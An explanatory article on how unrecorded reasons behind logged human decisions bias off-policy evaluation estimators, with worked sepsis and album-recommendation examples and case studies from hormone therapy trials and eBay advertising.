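# Confounding in off-policy estimators trained on logged human decisions

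## What does it mean to judge a new policy on old human decisions?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using records of decisions made under a different rule. It is useful when an organisation has records of past decisions and is considering a new rule, such as a hospital with treatment records or a website with a log of which advertisement each visitor saw. A trial would test the new rule directly, but trials can be slow, expensive or unethical. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) gives these as the reasons for using old records instead.

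The old decisions often came from people. A doctor, for example, notices things at the bedside that never reach the patient's file, and acts on them. An estimate of the new policy based only on the files can then be wrong, and adding more files does not correct the error.

### A record and its missing half

A patient in intensive care has sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Her file holds her age, vital signs and laboratory results. The doctor gives her a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and ninety days later she is alive. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) studied 19,275 such patients, with 47 features on file for each, in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*.

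The context, $x$, is the information in the file about the patient before the decision. The treatment is the action, $a$, and the result is the reward, $r$, here 1 for survival and 0 for death. Each action also has a potential outcome, $Y(a)$, the result that would follow if this patient received that action. Our patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without. She received the drug, so her file shows only the first, and nobody can ever observe the second. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem for websites, where the operator observes whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement shown but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one.

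A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context. The rule behind the archive is the logging policy, $\mu(a\mid x)$, and the rule under assessment is the target policy, $\pi(a\mid x)$. The probability that the logging policy takes a given action is that action's propensity. The value of the target policy is the average outcome that would follow if it made the decisions:

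$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid x]\Big].$$

The plain average of the logged rewards estimates the value of what the doctors already do. For any other policy, some of the outcomes in this formula are missing.

### Three estimators and five patients

The direct method fills the gap with predictions. The analyst fits a model $\hat r(x,a)$ of the reward and averages its predictions over the actions that the target policy would take:

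$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

The estimate depends entirely on the model. Dudík and colleagues note that analysts typically fit the model without knowing the target policy, so it may be accurate for the treatments that doctors favoured but poor for the ones the target policy would choose.

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) needs no reward model. It weights each logged reward by how much more, or less, often the target policy would have taken the logged action:

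$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i .$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the known or estimated propensity. Suppose the target policy gives everyone the drug, and the archive holds five patients. Doctors give the drug to 80 percent of severe cases and 50 percent of mild ones.

| Patient | Condition | Drug | Reward | Propensity of the logged action | Weight | Weight × reward |
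|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | severe | yes | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | severe | yes | 0 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 3 | severe | no | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | mild | yes | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | mild | no | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 3.25, and dividing by five gives an estimated survival rate of 0.65, compared with 0.60 in the raw records. Patients 3 and 5 get zero weight because the target policy would never have left them untreated. Patient 4 counts double because doctors treat half of the mild cases, so each treated case represents two.

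Suppose doctors had treated only 20 percent of mild cases. Patient 4's weight rises to 5 and the estimate becomes 1.25, an impossible survival rate of 125 percent. With correct propensities, IPS is right on average over many archives, but a few large weights can dominate the estimate from any single archive. One common remedy, used in *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions* (2020), is to set a minimum value for the propensities. Another is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which here gives 6.25/7.5, or about 0.83. Both remedies make the estimate more stable but introduce some bias.

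The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\hat r(x_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose a model fitted to earlier patients predicts a survival probability under the drug of 0.5 for severe cases and 0.9 for mild ones. The direct method then gives (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.9)/5 = 0.66. The corrections for patients 1 and 2 cancel, and patient 4 adds 2 × 0.1 to the sum before dividing by 5, so the doubly robust estimate is 0.70. With the 20 percent propensity, it would be 0.76, whereas IPS gave an impossible 1.25.

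The doubly robust estimator gets its name from its bias. Let $\Delta$ be the error of the reward model and $\varrho=\mu/\hat\mu$ the ratio of the correct propensity to the estimated one. Dudík and colleagues show that, when the logging policy is fixed, the bias of the direct method is the average of $\Delta$ under the target policy, and the bias of the doubly robust estimator is the average of $(1-\varrho)\Delta$. This second bias is zero if either the reward model or the propensity model is correct. If the propensities are off by 10 percent and the reward model is off by 0.1, the bias is about 0.01.

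They tested this on nine public classification datasets, in which the right answer is available for every action. They hid all but one randomly chosen action per example and repeated this 500 times. IPS and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, though the doubly robust estimates varied less, and the direct method had a much larger bias. The test conditions were favourable, however, because the researchers had randomised the actions themselves and knew every propensity exactly.

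### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The average of IPS over many archives takes two lines to work out, if the propensities are correct:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\,r\Big]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \mu(a\mid x)\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a]\Big]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a]\Big].$$

The result resembles the policy value, but it contains $\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a]$, the average outcome among patients with context $x$ who received treatment $a$. The policy value instead contains $\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid x]$, the average outcome if all patients with that context received it. Treating the two as equal requires assumptions about how the records were generated, because algebra alone can't derive one from the other.

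One assumption is consistency, which means that the logged reward must be the potential outcome of the logged action. This fails if the log records the wrong outcome, if the label "vasopressor" covers several different treatments, or if one patient's treatment affects another patient's result.

The assumption at issue throughout is unconfoundedness, which means that the potential outcomes are independent of the action given the context, $\{Y(a)\}\perp a\mid x$. In medical terms, Taufiq writes that the data must capture all the information that clinicians use to make treatment decisions. That is slightly stronger than necessary, since a doctor may also act on unrecorded information that has no bearing on the outcome, such as which ward has a free nurse, but not on an unrecorded sign of how ill the patient is.

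The division requires overlap, which means $\mu(a\mid x)$ must be above zero wherever $\pi(a\mid x)$ is. In practice, $\mu(a\mid x)$ should also not be tiny there, as patient 4 showed.

The doubly robust estimator needs all of this as well. It protects against errors in fitting $\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a]$ and $\mu(a\mid x)$, but an analyst could fit both perfectly and still estimate the wrong quantity. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the wider family of estimators with this kind of correction do not by themselves remove hidden confounding.

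### Designed logs and human logs

When software chooses the actions, an engineer can satisfy unconfoundedness by design. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) considers a streaming platform with one prominent recommendation on its home page. The platform draws the item at random with probabilities it sets itself, so the propensities are known and nothing outside the recorded context can influence the draw. The designer can also choose probabilities that suit the evaluation. In a simulation with 10,000 items and a target policy that favours the ten best, 1,000 records from a log concentrated on promising items gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 records from a uniform log. Consistency may still fail, for instance in feeds that show several items at once or on platforms where users influence one another.

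Medicine also has logs of decisions that were randomized by design. Rawat describes the first HeartSteps trial, in which a phone app sent an activity suggestion with probability 0.6 at each of five moments a day over 42 days. The analysis covered 37 adults. A policy of sending suggestions only at home or at work scored higher than sending none, but the 95 percent interval for the difference, −0.016 to 0.402 on a logarithmic scale of steps, included zero. This is ordinary statistical uncertainty, which more participants would reduce.

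A doctor does not draw treatments at random from a list of probabilities. The analyst has to estimate her propensities from the same files, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) describes the quality of the whole evaluation as critically dependent on how well this goes. There are two ways for it to go badly. The model of the doctor's behaviour may be poor, which better modelling and more records can improve. Or the inputs may be missing. A model can only condition on what the file holds, and what it yields is the nominal propensity. The true propensity conditions on everything the doctor used. An unrecorded variable that influences both her choice and the outcome is an unobserved confounder, and it leaves the nominal propensity useless for recovering the policy value however precisely the analyst knows it. (The log itself cannot reveal that this has happened, for reasons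 that the next section sets out.)

Many real archives mix randomised and non-randomised decisions. In a large trial of depression treatments that Rawat describes, researchers randomised the specific treatment within each patient's stated preference, but the choice between switching treatment and adding to the current one was not random. An analyst evaluating a rule for switching therefore has observational data, even though it comes from a randomised trial.

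### Decisions in sequence

Sepsis treatment is a series of decisions, each of which changes the patient's condition before the next. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the patient is in a state $s_t$ at each step $t$, the decision maker takes an action $a_t$, and the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Gottesman and colleagues divided each stay into four-hour intervals, with 25 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and assigned a reward only at the end, based on whether the patient survived.

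The direct method now requires an action-value function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$: the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy from then on. It obeys a recursion,

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q^\pi(s',a')\,\Big|\,s,a\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The IPS weight for a whole stay becomes a product over its steps:

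$$w=\prod_{t=0}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) extends the doubly robust correction to this setting by applying it at every step.

Products of this kind quickly become unreliable as the number of decisions grows. If a doctor agrees with the target policy half the time, the probability of agreeing throughout a stay of 13 intervals, the average in the sepsis data, is 1 in 8,192. Of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test set, only about 25 had any weight under the learned policy, and those patients stayed 3.7 intervals on average. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action gave weight to only 167. In a five-state simulation, Rawat calculates that the variance of the product grows from 2.8 over four decisions to about 5.8 billion over 64.

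Unlike the context, the state also has to summarise the patient's whole history. The Markov assumption permits that compression, but Rawat warns that it does not replace unconfoundedness. If the summary omits something the doctor responded to, a recorded confounder becomes an unobserved one. The choice of summary can also change the treatment recommendations. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters and reran the sorting from other random starts, the new recommendations agreed with the original ones only 26 percent of the time.

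### Four faults that look alike

Gottesman and colleagues also scored a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors to anyone. Under one of their weighted estimators, it appeared to beat every other policy. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) cites the risk of such a result as one reason to omit off-policy evaluation of sepsis treatment altogether. When scoring a never-treat policy, the estimator can give weight only to patients whom doctors left untreated, and these patients were at lower risk to begin with. At least two problems, including confounding, could distort the estimate, and they need different remedies.

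Confounding means that untreated patients differ from treated ones in the same recorded state. For example, a doctor may see two patients with the same recorded state, notice that one looks worse, and treat only that one. Adding more records of the same kind does not remove the resulting error. Confounding also affects cruder measures. Some researchers plot mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose an algorithm recommends, and treat low mortality at zero gap as evidence for the algorithm. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for random doses and for no treatment, and got much the same curve, largely because sicker patients receive higher doses.

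Lack of overlap is a separate problem from confounding. Doctors hardly ever leave the sickest patients untreated, so the logged data contain almost no evidence about what would happen if they did, even if every relevant variable is recorded. In the sepsis data, a standard learning algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for these patients because the data showed bad outcomes under their usual treatments and had no record of the alternative. More data help if an action is rare, but not if it never occurs. Pessimism, which means choosing policies by a low estimate of their value, addresses this problem.

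Even perfect randomisation does not correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. An analyst might prefer to reward stable blood pressure because it can be measured within hours, while death may take weeks, but Gottesman and colleagues caution that such short-term goals may not track mortality closely. For a website, the convenient reward is the click. The estimate may be accurate for clicks, but reweighting the data cannot show how closely clicks reflect what users value.

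Finally, the world may change once the new policy is in use. Dudík and colleagues assume that the distribution of contexts and the distribution of rewards for a given action in a given context both stay fixed. But a recommender that shows people different things for a year may well alter what they click on, and a hospital that treats earlier may send different patients to intensive care. An estimate that is correct for the logged period can therefore be wrong after deployment, even if the old decisions were randomised.

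## How do unrecorded reasons bias the estimate, and can the logs reveal it?

Patients often reach an emergency department with no existing record in that hospital's system, and one of them may have undiagnosed heart failure. The condition can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the first dose of antibiotics, and it also lowers her chances of survival. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) took this example from a conversation with an emergency physician in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*. Patients who got antibiotics late will have died more often partly because more of them had heart failure, but an analyst who has only the hospital's records will attribute all of the extra deaths to the delay.

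A doctor's clinical intuition, the example in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), causes the same trouble whenever the intuition is any good.

### Two routes between action and outcome

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here, one arrow runs from the action to the reward, which is the effect the analyst wants to measure. Two more run from a hidden variable $u$, such as the failing heart, one to the action and one to the reward. The path from action to reward through $u$ is called a back-door path, and it can produce a correlation between them even if the action has no effect on the reward.

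*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) contrasts this diagram with the situation after deployment. The target policy chooses actions from the recorded context alone, so there is no longer an arrow from $u$ to the action, but $u$ still affects the reward.

In symbols, the log yields

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a]=\sum_u P(u\mid x,a)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,u,a],$$

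whereas the policy value needs

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid x]=\sum_u P(u\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,u,a].$$

The second formula is the back-door adjustment. It is valid if $x$ and $u$ together include every common cause of action and reward. Both lines average the same quantities and differ only in the weights. The first uses the mix of hidden types among people who received the action, the second the mix among everyone with that context. Bayes' rule connects the two:

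$$P(u\mid x,a)=P(u\mid x)\,\frac{\mu(a\mid x,u)}{\mu(a\mid x)}.$$

The fraction is the true propensity divided by the nominal one. If the logger gives an action to some hidden type of person twice as often as to people in general, that type appears twice as often as it should among the action's recorded outcomes.

### Two albums and two audiences

Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, give an example that can be worked by hand. A service can recommend one of two items, here called a jazz album ($a_0$) and a pop album ($a_1$). Jazz fans make up 40 percent of listeners. They always like the jazz album, for a reward of 1, and other listeners never do. The pop album earns an average reward of 0.7 in both groups. Whoever chooses the albums knows each listener's taste and picks the better album for that listener 90 percent of the time.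 The log records the album and the reward but not the listener's taste.

For 1,000 listeners, the numbers come out as follows.

| Audience | Album | Listeners | Average reward | True propensity | Nominal propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz fans | jazz | 360 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| Jazz fans | pop | 40 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Others | jazz | 60 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| Others | pop | 540 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.58 |

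The analyst sees 420 recommendations of the jazz album, 360 of them successful, and estimates its value as 360/420, or about 0.86. But if the service recommended the album to everyone, only the 40 percent who are fans would like it, so its true value is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.40. The analyst's estimate for the pop album, 0.70, is correct, so the analyst wrongly ranks the jazz album above it.

The existing choices earn about 0.77 per listener. A manager who trusted the log would switch everyone to jazz, expecting the average to rise to 0.86, but it would fall to 0.40.

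(Two details in the paper look like slips. Its table of estimated propensities appears to exchange the shares of the two albums, so the shares here come from its audience, reward and logging tables. Its back-door formula also omits the weights $P(u)$. Without them the pop album would be worth 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, which is impossible for a reward that never exceeds 1.)

Inverse propensity scoring has the same error if it uses the nominal propensity. To evaluate the policy "always jazz", it gives each of the 420 jazz records a weight of 1/0.42, or 2.38. The 360 fans count as 857 listeners and the 60 others as 143, although the population contains 400 fans and 600 others. With the true propensities, each fan would get a weight of 1.11 and each of the others a weight of 10, so the two groups would count as 400 and 600 listeners and the estimate would be 0.40.

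That second calculation uses a listener's taste only to determine the propensity. If someone had recorded the propensity, 0.9 or 0.1, beside each choice when it was made, the analyst could have evaluated "always jazz" correctly without knowing who the jazz fans were. But people who decide by judgement usually have no such number to record.

### How large the bias is, and in which direction

Jeunen and London obtain the bias by subtracting the average IPS estimate with true propensities, which equals the policy value, from the average with nominal ones. In the notation used here,

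$$\text{Bias}=\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\pi(a\mid x)\left(\frac{1}{\mu(a\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\mu(a\mid x,u)}\right)\right].$$

For "always jazz", only the fans' jazz records have a reward above zero, so the bias is 0.36 × (1/0.42 − 1/0.9) ≈ 0.86 − 0.40 = 0.46.

Averaging over the logged actions puts the same formula in a form that is easier to interpret:

$$\text{Bias}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_u\big(\mu(a\mid x,u),\;\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,u,a]\,\big|\,x\big)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\right].$$

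The covariance measures whether the hidden types who get the action more often also do better with it. It is zero if $u$ affects only the action or only the reward. The estimate for the pop album was therefore right, because both audiences liked the album equally, even though the logger's knowledge of taste strongly affected who got it.

The estimator overestimates an action's value if the logger reserves it for people who will do well with it, as in the jazz album example, and underestimates it if the logger reserves it for people who are likely to do badly anyway, as when doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients. Because the estimator divides by the nominal propensity, a given covariance causes a larger error for rare actions, which are often the ones a new policy would use more.

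None of this lets the analyst correct the estimate, because the formula requires the true propensity and the average reward for each hidden type, and the log contains neither.

A more skilful logger makes the problem worse. If the logger's error rate is $\varepsilon$, the apparent value of the jazz album is

$$\frac{0.4(1-\varepsilon)}{0.4(1-\varepsilon)+0.6\,\varepsilon}.$$

The apparent value is 1.00 for a logger who never errs, 0.73 at an error rate of 20 percent and 0.61 at 30 percent. It equals 0.70 at $\varepsilon = 2/9$, so the ranking stays wrong until the error rate passes about 22 percent. At 50 percent, the choices no longer depend on taste, and the apparent value is the correct 0.40. In a simulation with two million records, Jeunen and London likewise found that IPS with estimated propensities chose the wrong item until the logger's choices were random enough.

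The perfect logger also violates overlap. Only the jazz audience ever gets the jazz album, so the log has no evidence about how other listeners would respond to it. The nominal propensity is still 0.40, well above zero, so an analyst who used it to check overlap would not notice the problem.

### Other estimators and larger logs

Because the logs don't record taste, the best possible reward model predicts 0.86 for the jazz album, so the direct method's estimate for "always jazz" is 0.86 again. A more flexible model would not help, because 0.86 is the correct average reward among listeners who received the album.

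Self-normalised IPS, which divides by the sum of the weights, also gives 0.86 because the weights in the example add up to 1,000.

The doubly robust correction does not help either. The 360 fans each did better than predicted by 0.143, and the 60 others each did worse by 0.857. Both groups have the same nominal weight, so the errors cancel exactly and the estimate stays at 0.86. The reward and propensity models are both perfect, but neither includes the missing variable. Namkoong and colleagues likewise note that in estimators for sequences of decisions, including doubly robust ones, neither the outcome model nor the weights can correct for the confounder.

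More records narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. A 95 percent confidence interval for the jazz album would run from about 0.82 to 0.89 with 1,000 listeners, and from about 0.856 to 0.858 with two million. Both intervals are far from the true value of 0.40.

### Why the usual checks pass

Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, describe two tests for faulty propensities that they used on a commercial search engine with randomised choices. The arithmetic mean test compares how often an action occurs with how often the logged propensities imply it should. For a given action, the harmonic mean test weights each record by $1/p$ if the action was taken and $1/(1-p)$ if it was not, where $p$ is the action's logged propensity. The weights should average 2 if the propensities are correct. Li and colleagues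 caution that such tests detect only some problems with the data.

London and Joachims (2022), in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*, proposed a check that needs only the propensity of the action taken. It computes the average IPS weight, which should be 1 for any target policy. The check is good at finding two common faults: the logger never takes some action in certain contexts, or a later filter, such as a rule against showing adult content to minors, removes some choices after the system has logged their propensities. In synthetic logs of 100,000 records with ten actions, the check rarely missed the first fault if the rarest action was unavailable in at least 10 percent of records. London and Joachims acknowledged that some faults leave the average at 1.

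A year later, London and Jeunen proved that confounding can be one of them. Suppose the analyst estimates propensities from the log and, with enough data, arrives at the exact nominal propensity. Within any recorded context $x$, the average weight is then

$$\sum_u P(u\mid x)\sum_a \mu(a\mid x,u)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}
=\sum_a \frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\sum_u P(u\mid x)\,\mu(a\mid x,u)
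=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)=1.$$

The inner sum over $u$ is the nominal propensity, so it cancels. Their theorem covers the case without recorded context, but the same steps work within each context. Dividing the log into finer groups by recorded variables would therefore not expose the problem.

The album log passes all three tests. Jazz appears 420 times out of 1,000, as expected from a propensity of 0.42. The harmonic average is 0.42/0.42 + 0.58/0.58 = 2, and the average weight for "always jazz" is 420 × 2.38/1,000 = 1. Li and colleagues found these tests useful because a machine had logged its own probabilities, which could have failed to match what users were shown. When the analyst derives the propensities from the observed choices, the tests compare those choices with themselves.

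### One log, two possible worlds

Even a cleverer test would fail if it used only the log. Consider a second service with no jazz fans, where every listener has an 86 percent chance of liking the jazz album and a 70 percent chance of liking the pop album. Its software recommends jazz at random 42 percent of the time. This service would produce the same kind of log as the first, with the same frequency of every combination of album and reward. Any test that uses only the log must therefore give the same result for both services, even though always recommending jazz is the better policy only in the second.

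The construction works for any log of contexts, actions and rewards. One can always suppose that the actions were drawn at random with the nominal propensities, and that anyone with the same context would have received the recorded rewards. Such a log alone therefore cannot be used to test unconfoundedness. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general principle that if two models imply the same distribution of observed data but different values for a policy, the data cannot identify that policy's value.

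The paper's example has two options, and the log shows the second one 80 percent of the time. In one version, the logged average rewards are 0 for the first option and 0.375 for the second. If the choices were random, these averages are the true values and the second option is better. But if a hidden confounder affected the choices, the true values could instead be 0.4 and 0.3, which would make the first option better.

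The same work includes a simulation of the confounded case, using an algorithm that tries both options and favours whichever might still turn out best. The algorithm found the better option after a few trials when it started with no records. When it started with 5,000 confounded records, it favoured the worse option and did not fully correct the bias until the end of 10,000 trials.

### Evidence from outside the log

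The people who made the decisions are the easiest source of outside evidence to consult. The physician who spoke to Namkoong and colleagues could name a confounder that no analysis of the files would have revealed. Analysts can put such knowledge into a causal diagram and check whether the recorded variables block every back-door path. The result depends on the diagram, however, and Liu and Xie (2025) note in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* that different diagrams can correspond to the same distribution of data.

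Another check, reportedly dating to the 1980s, uses a pseudo-outcome, which is something the treatment cannot have affected. For example, an analyst might test whether early antibiotics predict how often a patient was in hospital the year before. An association that remains after adjusting for the recorded variables would suggest that the treated patients differed in some unrecorded way. Finding no association would be weaker evidence that they did not, since the hidden difference might be unrelated to earlier hospital stays.

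Records from several hospitals allow a different test. Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, fit two models in each hospital, one predicting who gets treated and one predicting how patients fare. They assume that differences between hospitals in treatment habits are unrelated to differences in how patients respond. A hidden confounder can make the two models' coefficients vary together across hospitals, because its influence mixes the treatment model's coefficients into those of the outcome model.

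The test needs no randomised data, but it relies on an assumption that may be false. Hospitals that treat more aggressively may also have better nursing, and the test could then signal confounding even when there is none within any hospital. Karlsson and Krijthe accept that a rejection does not show which of their assumptions has failed. They also mention tests based on instrumental variables, which need an extra assumption too.

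A randomised trial gives the most direct evidence. Liu and Xie estimate the treatment effect once from a trial and once from observational records, then use resampling to judge whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. In the log, jazz appears to beat pop by 0.16, but pop really beats jazz by 0.30. Two million logged recommendations could not reveal this error, but a trial with 100 listeners per album probably would, because it would estimate the difference with a standard error of about 0.07.

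The comparison is fair only if the treatment has the same average effect in both groups. Otherwise a discrepancy may come from differences between the groups rather than from confounding. Agreement does not rule out confounding either. Liu and Xie treat a non-significant difference as a sign that unconfoundedness is plausible, but a small trial can easily miss a moderate bias, and biases in opposite directions can cancel in an overall average. The trial also tests only the actions it includes, so agreement about the timing of antibiotics would give no assurance about decisions to put patients on a ventilator.

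## How large is the error in real records?

When researchers run a randomised trial of a decision that people also make in the ordinary way, they can compare the trial's result with an estimate from ordinary records. Accounts of such comparisons usually start with the economist Robert LaLonde, who in 1986 used the econometric methods of the day to try to reproduce an experiment's estimate of how an employment programme affected earnings, and could not. Dehejia and Wahba (1999) reanalysed his data and argued that such methods estimate the effect accurately if the treated and untreated groups overlap enough and no unrecorded variable influences the outcome. Glazerman, Levy and Myers (2003) reviewed comparisons from welfare and job training and found that non-experimental methods sometimes came close to the experimental result and sometimes missed by enough to change a policy decision.

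### A pill that seemed to protect the heart

In the early 1990s about six million women in the United States took a daily combination of oestrogen and a progestin after menopause. The pill relieves symptoms such as hot flushes, and many doctors believed it also protected the heart. Their evidence came from observational studies of women who had made their own choices about treatment. Prentice, in *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research*, puts the apparent reduction in coronary heart disease at 40 to 50 percent. A 1998 meta-analysis cited in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* gave a 34 percent reduction for the combined pill, with a confidence interval from 16 to 47 percent.

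The Women's Health Initiative then randomised 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to the combined pill or a placebo. The American institute running the trial stopped it early, in July 2002. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease, which compares the rate of new cases in the two groups, was 1.24 overall (95 percent interval 1.00 to 1.54) and 1.81 in the first year of use. The trial suggested that the pill caused some heart disease, although it had earlier appeared to prevent a large share of it.

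(Accounts differ on why the trial ended. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, attribute the decision to heart disease, but the institute's own announcement, NHLBI (2002), gives the reason as breast cancer and a lack of overall benefit.)

The same programme also followed women who had chosen for themselves whether to take hormones, which makes the comparison unusually direct. Prentice, Langer and colleagues (2005) analysed 53,054 of these women in *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*. A third were taking the combined pill when they joined. After adjustment for age, the hazard ratios for heart disease, stroke and blood clots were 39 to 48 percent lower than in the trial. Lowering the trial's hazard ratio of 1.24 for heart disease by that much gives 0.64 to 0.76, which would make a harmful treatment look strongly protective.

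Unobserved confounding turned out to explain at most part of the error. Women who asked for hormones may have been healthier, or more careful about their health, in ways that nobody recorded. For some years this was the standard explanation, and Kallus and Zhou still use the example that way.

### When the counting starts

The trial followed women from the day they began treatment. Most observational studies had enrolled women who were already taking the pill, and this difference alone can reverse a result.

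Suppose 1,000 women start the pill and 1,000 comparable women do not. In the first year the users have 18 heart attacks and the others have 10. After that the users have 8 a year, perhaps because the most vulnerable have already had theirs, and the others still have 10. After five years each group has had 50. Researchers who enrol the users only after their first year would count the remaining 32 heart attacks against 40 and conclude that the pill reduces the risk by 20 percent, even if the women had been assigned to the pill at random.

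Something similar happened with the real data. According to *Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference*, most current users in the observational studies were past the initial period of raised risk when follow-up began. After controlling for recorded confounders, the observational hazard ratios were still well below the trial's. Once Prentice and his colleagues also accounted for the time since each woman had started treatment, the two sources agreed closely on heart disease. The observational hazard ratio was then about 0.9 times the trial's for heart disease and blood clots, and about 0.7 times for stroke. (Prentice's commentary gives these ratios as trial to observational, but its text makes clear that the observational figure for stroke was the lower one.) He takes the remaining gap for stroke as a sign of some residual bias.

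Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, tested the same idea on the Nurses' Health Study, a separate cohort that had done much to establish the belief that the pill was beneficial. Nurses in the study answered a questionnaire every two years, and earlier analyses had classed each nurse by her latest answer. A woman who started and stopped the pill between two questionnaires was therefore counted as a non-user throughout, and any harm it had done her was counted among the non-users.

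Hernán and colleagues reorganised the records into a series of imitation trials. At the start of each two-year period, they took the women who would have been eligible for the real trial, split them by whether they started the pill in that period, and followed both groups from that point. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.42 in the first two years (interval 0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 over the whole follow-up (0.78 to 1.18). They concluded that differences in length of follow-up and time since menopause could largely explain the discrepancy with the trial.

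Time since menopause matters because the pill may affect younger and older women differently. In the nurses' data, the hazard ratio was 0.84 for women who started within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the rest, though chance could produce a difference of that size (p = 0.08). *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* gives figures from the trial of 0.89 for the first ten years after menopause, 1.22 for the next ten and 1.71 after that. Prentice did not think the trial showed such an interaction. If the pattern is real, the two kinds of study disagreed partly because they measured the effect in different women, and that part of the disagreement was not error.

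In off-policy evaluation terms, the policy decides whether a woman should start the pill. "Currently taking it" is a poor record of that decision because it leaves out everyone who started and then stopped, fell ill or died. Reorganising the same records can fix this kind of error, but it can't recover a confounder that nobody recorded. Many epidemiologists now begin by describing the trial they would have liked to run, then arrange their records to match it. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* says this practice has exposed avoidable flaws behind many long-standing disagreements between observational studies and trials.

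This result calls for some caution, though, because Hernán and colleagues knew what the trial had found before they began. Prentice asks whether anyone would have identified the early rise in heart disease without the trial. His doubt seems fair, since a hazard ratio of 1.42 with an interval reaching down to 0.92 would hardly have persuaded doctors to abandon a treatment they believed in.

### Advertisements shown to people who were going to buy anyway

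Advertising offers cleaner tests, because a company can randomise millions of people at little cost and see the result within weeks. The likely confounder is also easy to identify. Someone who searches for "eBay running shoes", sees an eBay advertisement and then buys shoes on eBay had probably decided to go there before the advertisement appeared. Kallus and Zhou name purchase intent and customer loyalty as the variables that earlier estimates had missed.

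Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) measured the error at eBay by switching off search advertising in some regions of the United States and leaving it on in others. A conventional regression of sales on advertising spending implied a return of more than 1,600 percent, even with controls for region and date. In the experiment, the average return was about minus 63 percent, a loss of about 63 cents on each dollar spent. The advertisements brought in new and infrequent customers, but most of the money was spent on advertisements shown to regular customers, whose purchases hardly changed.

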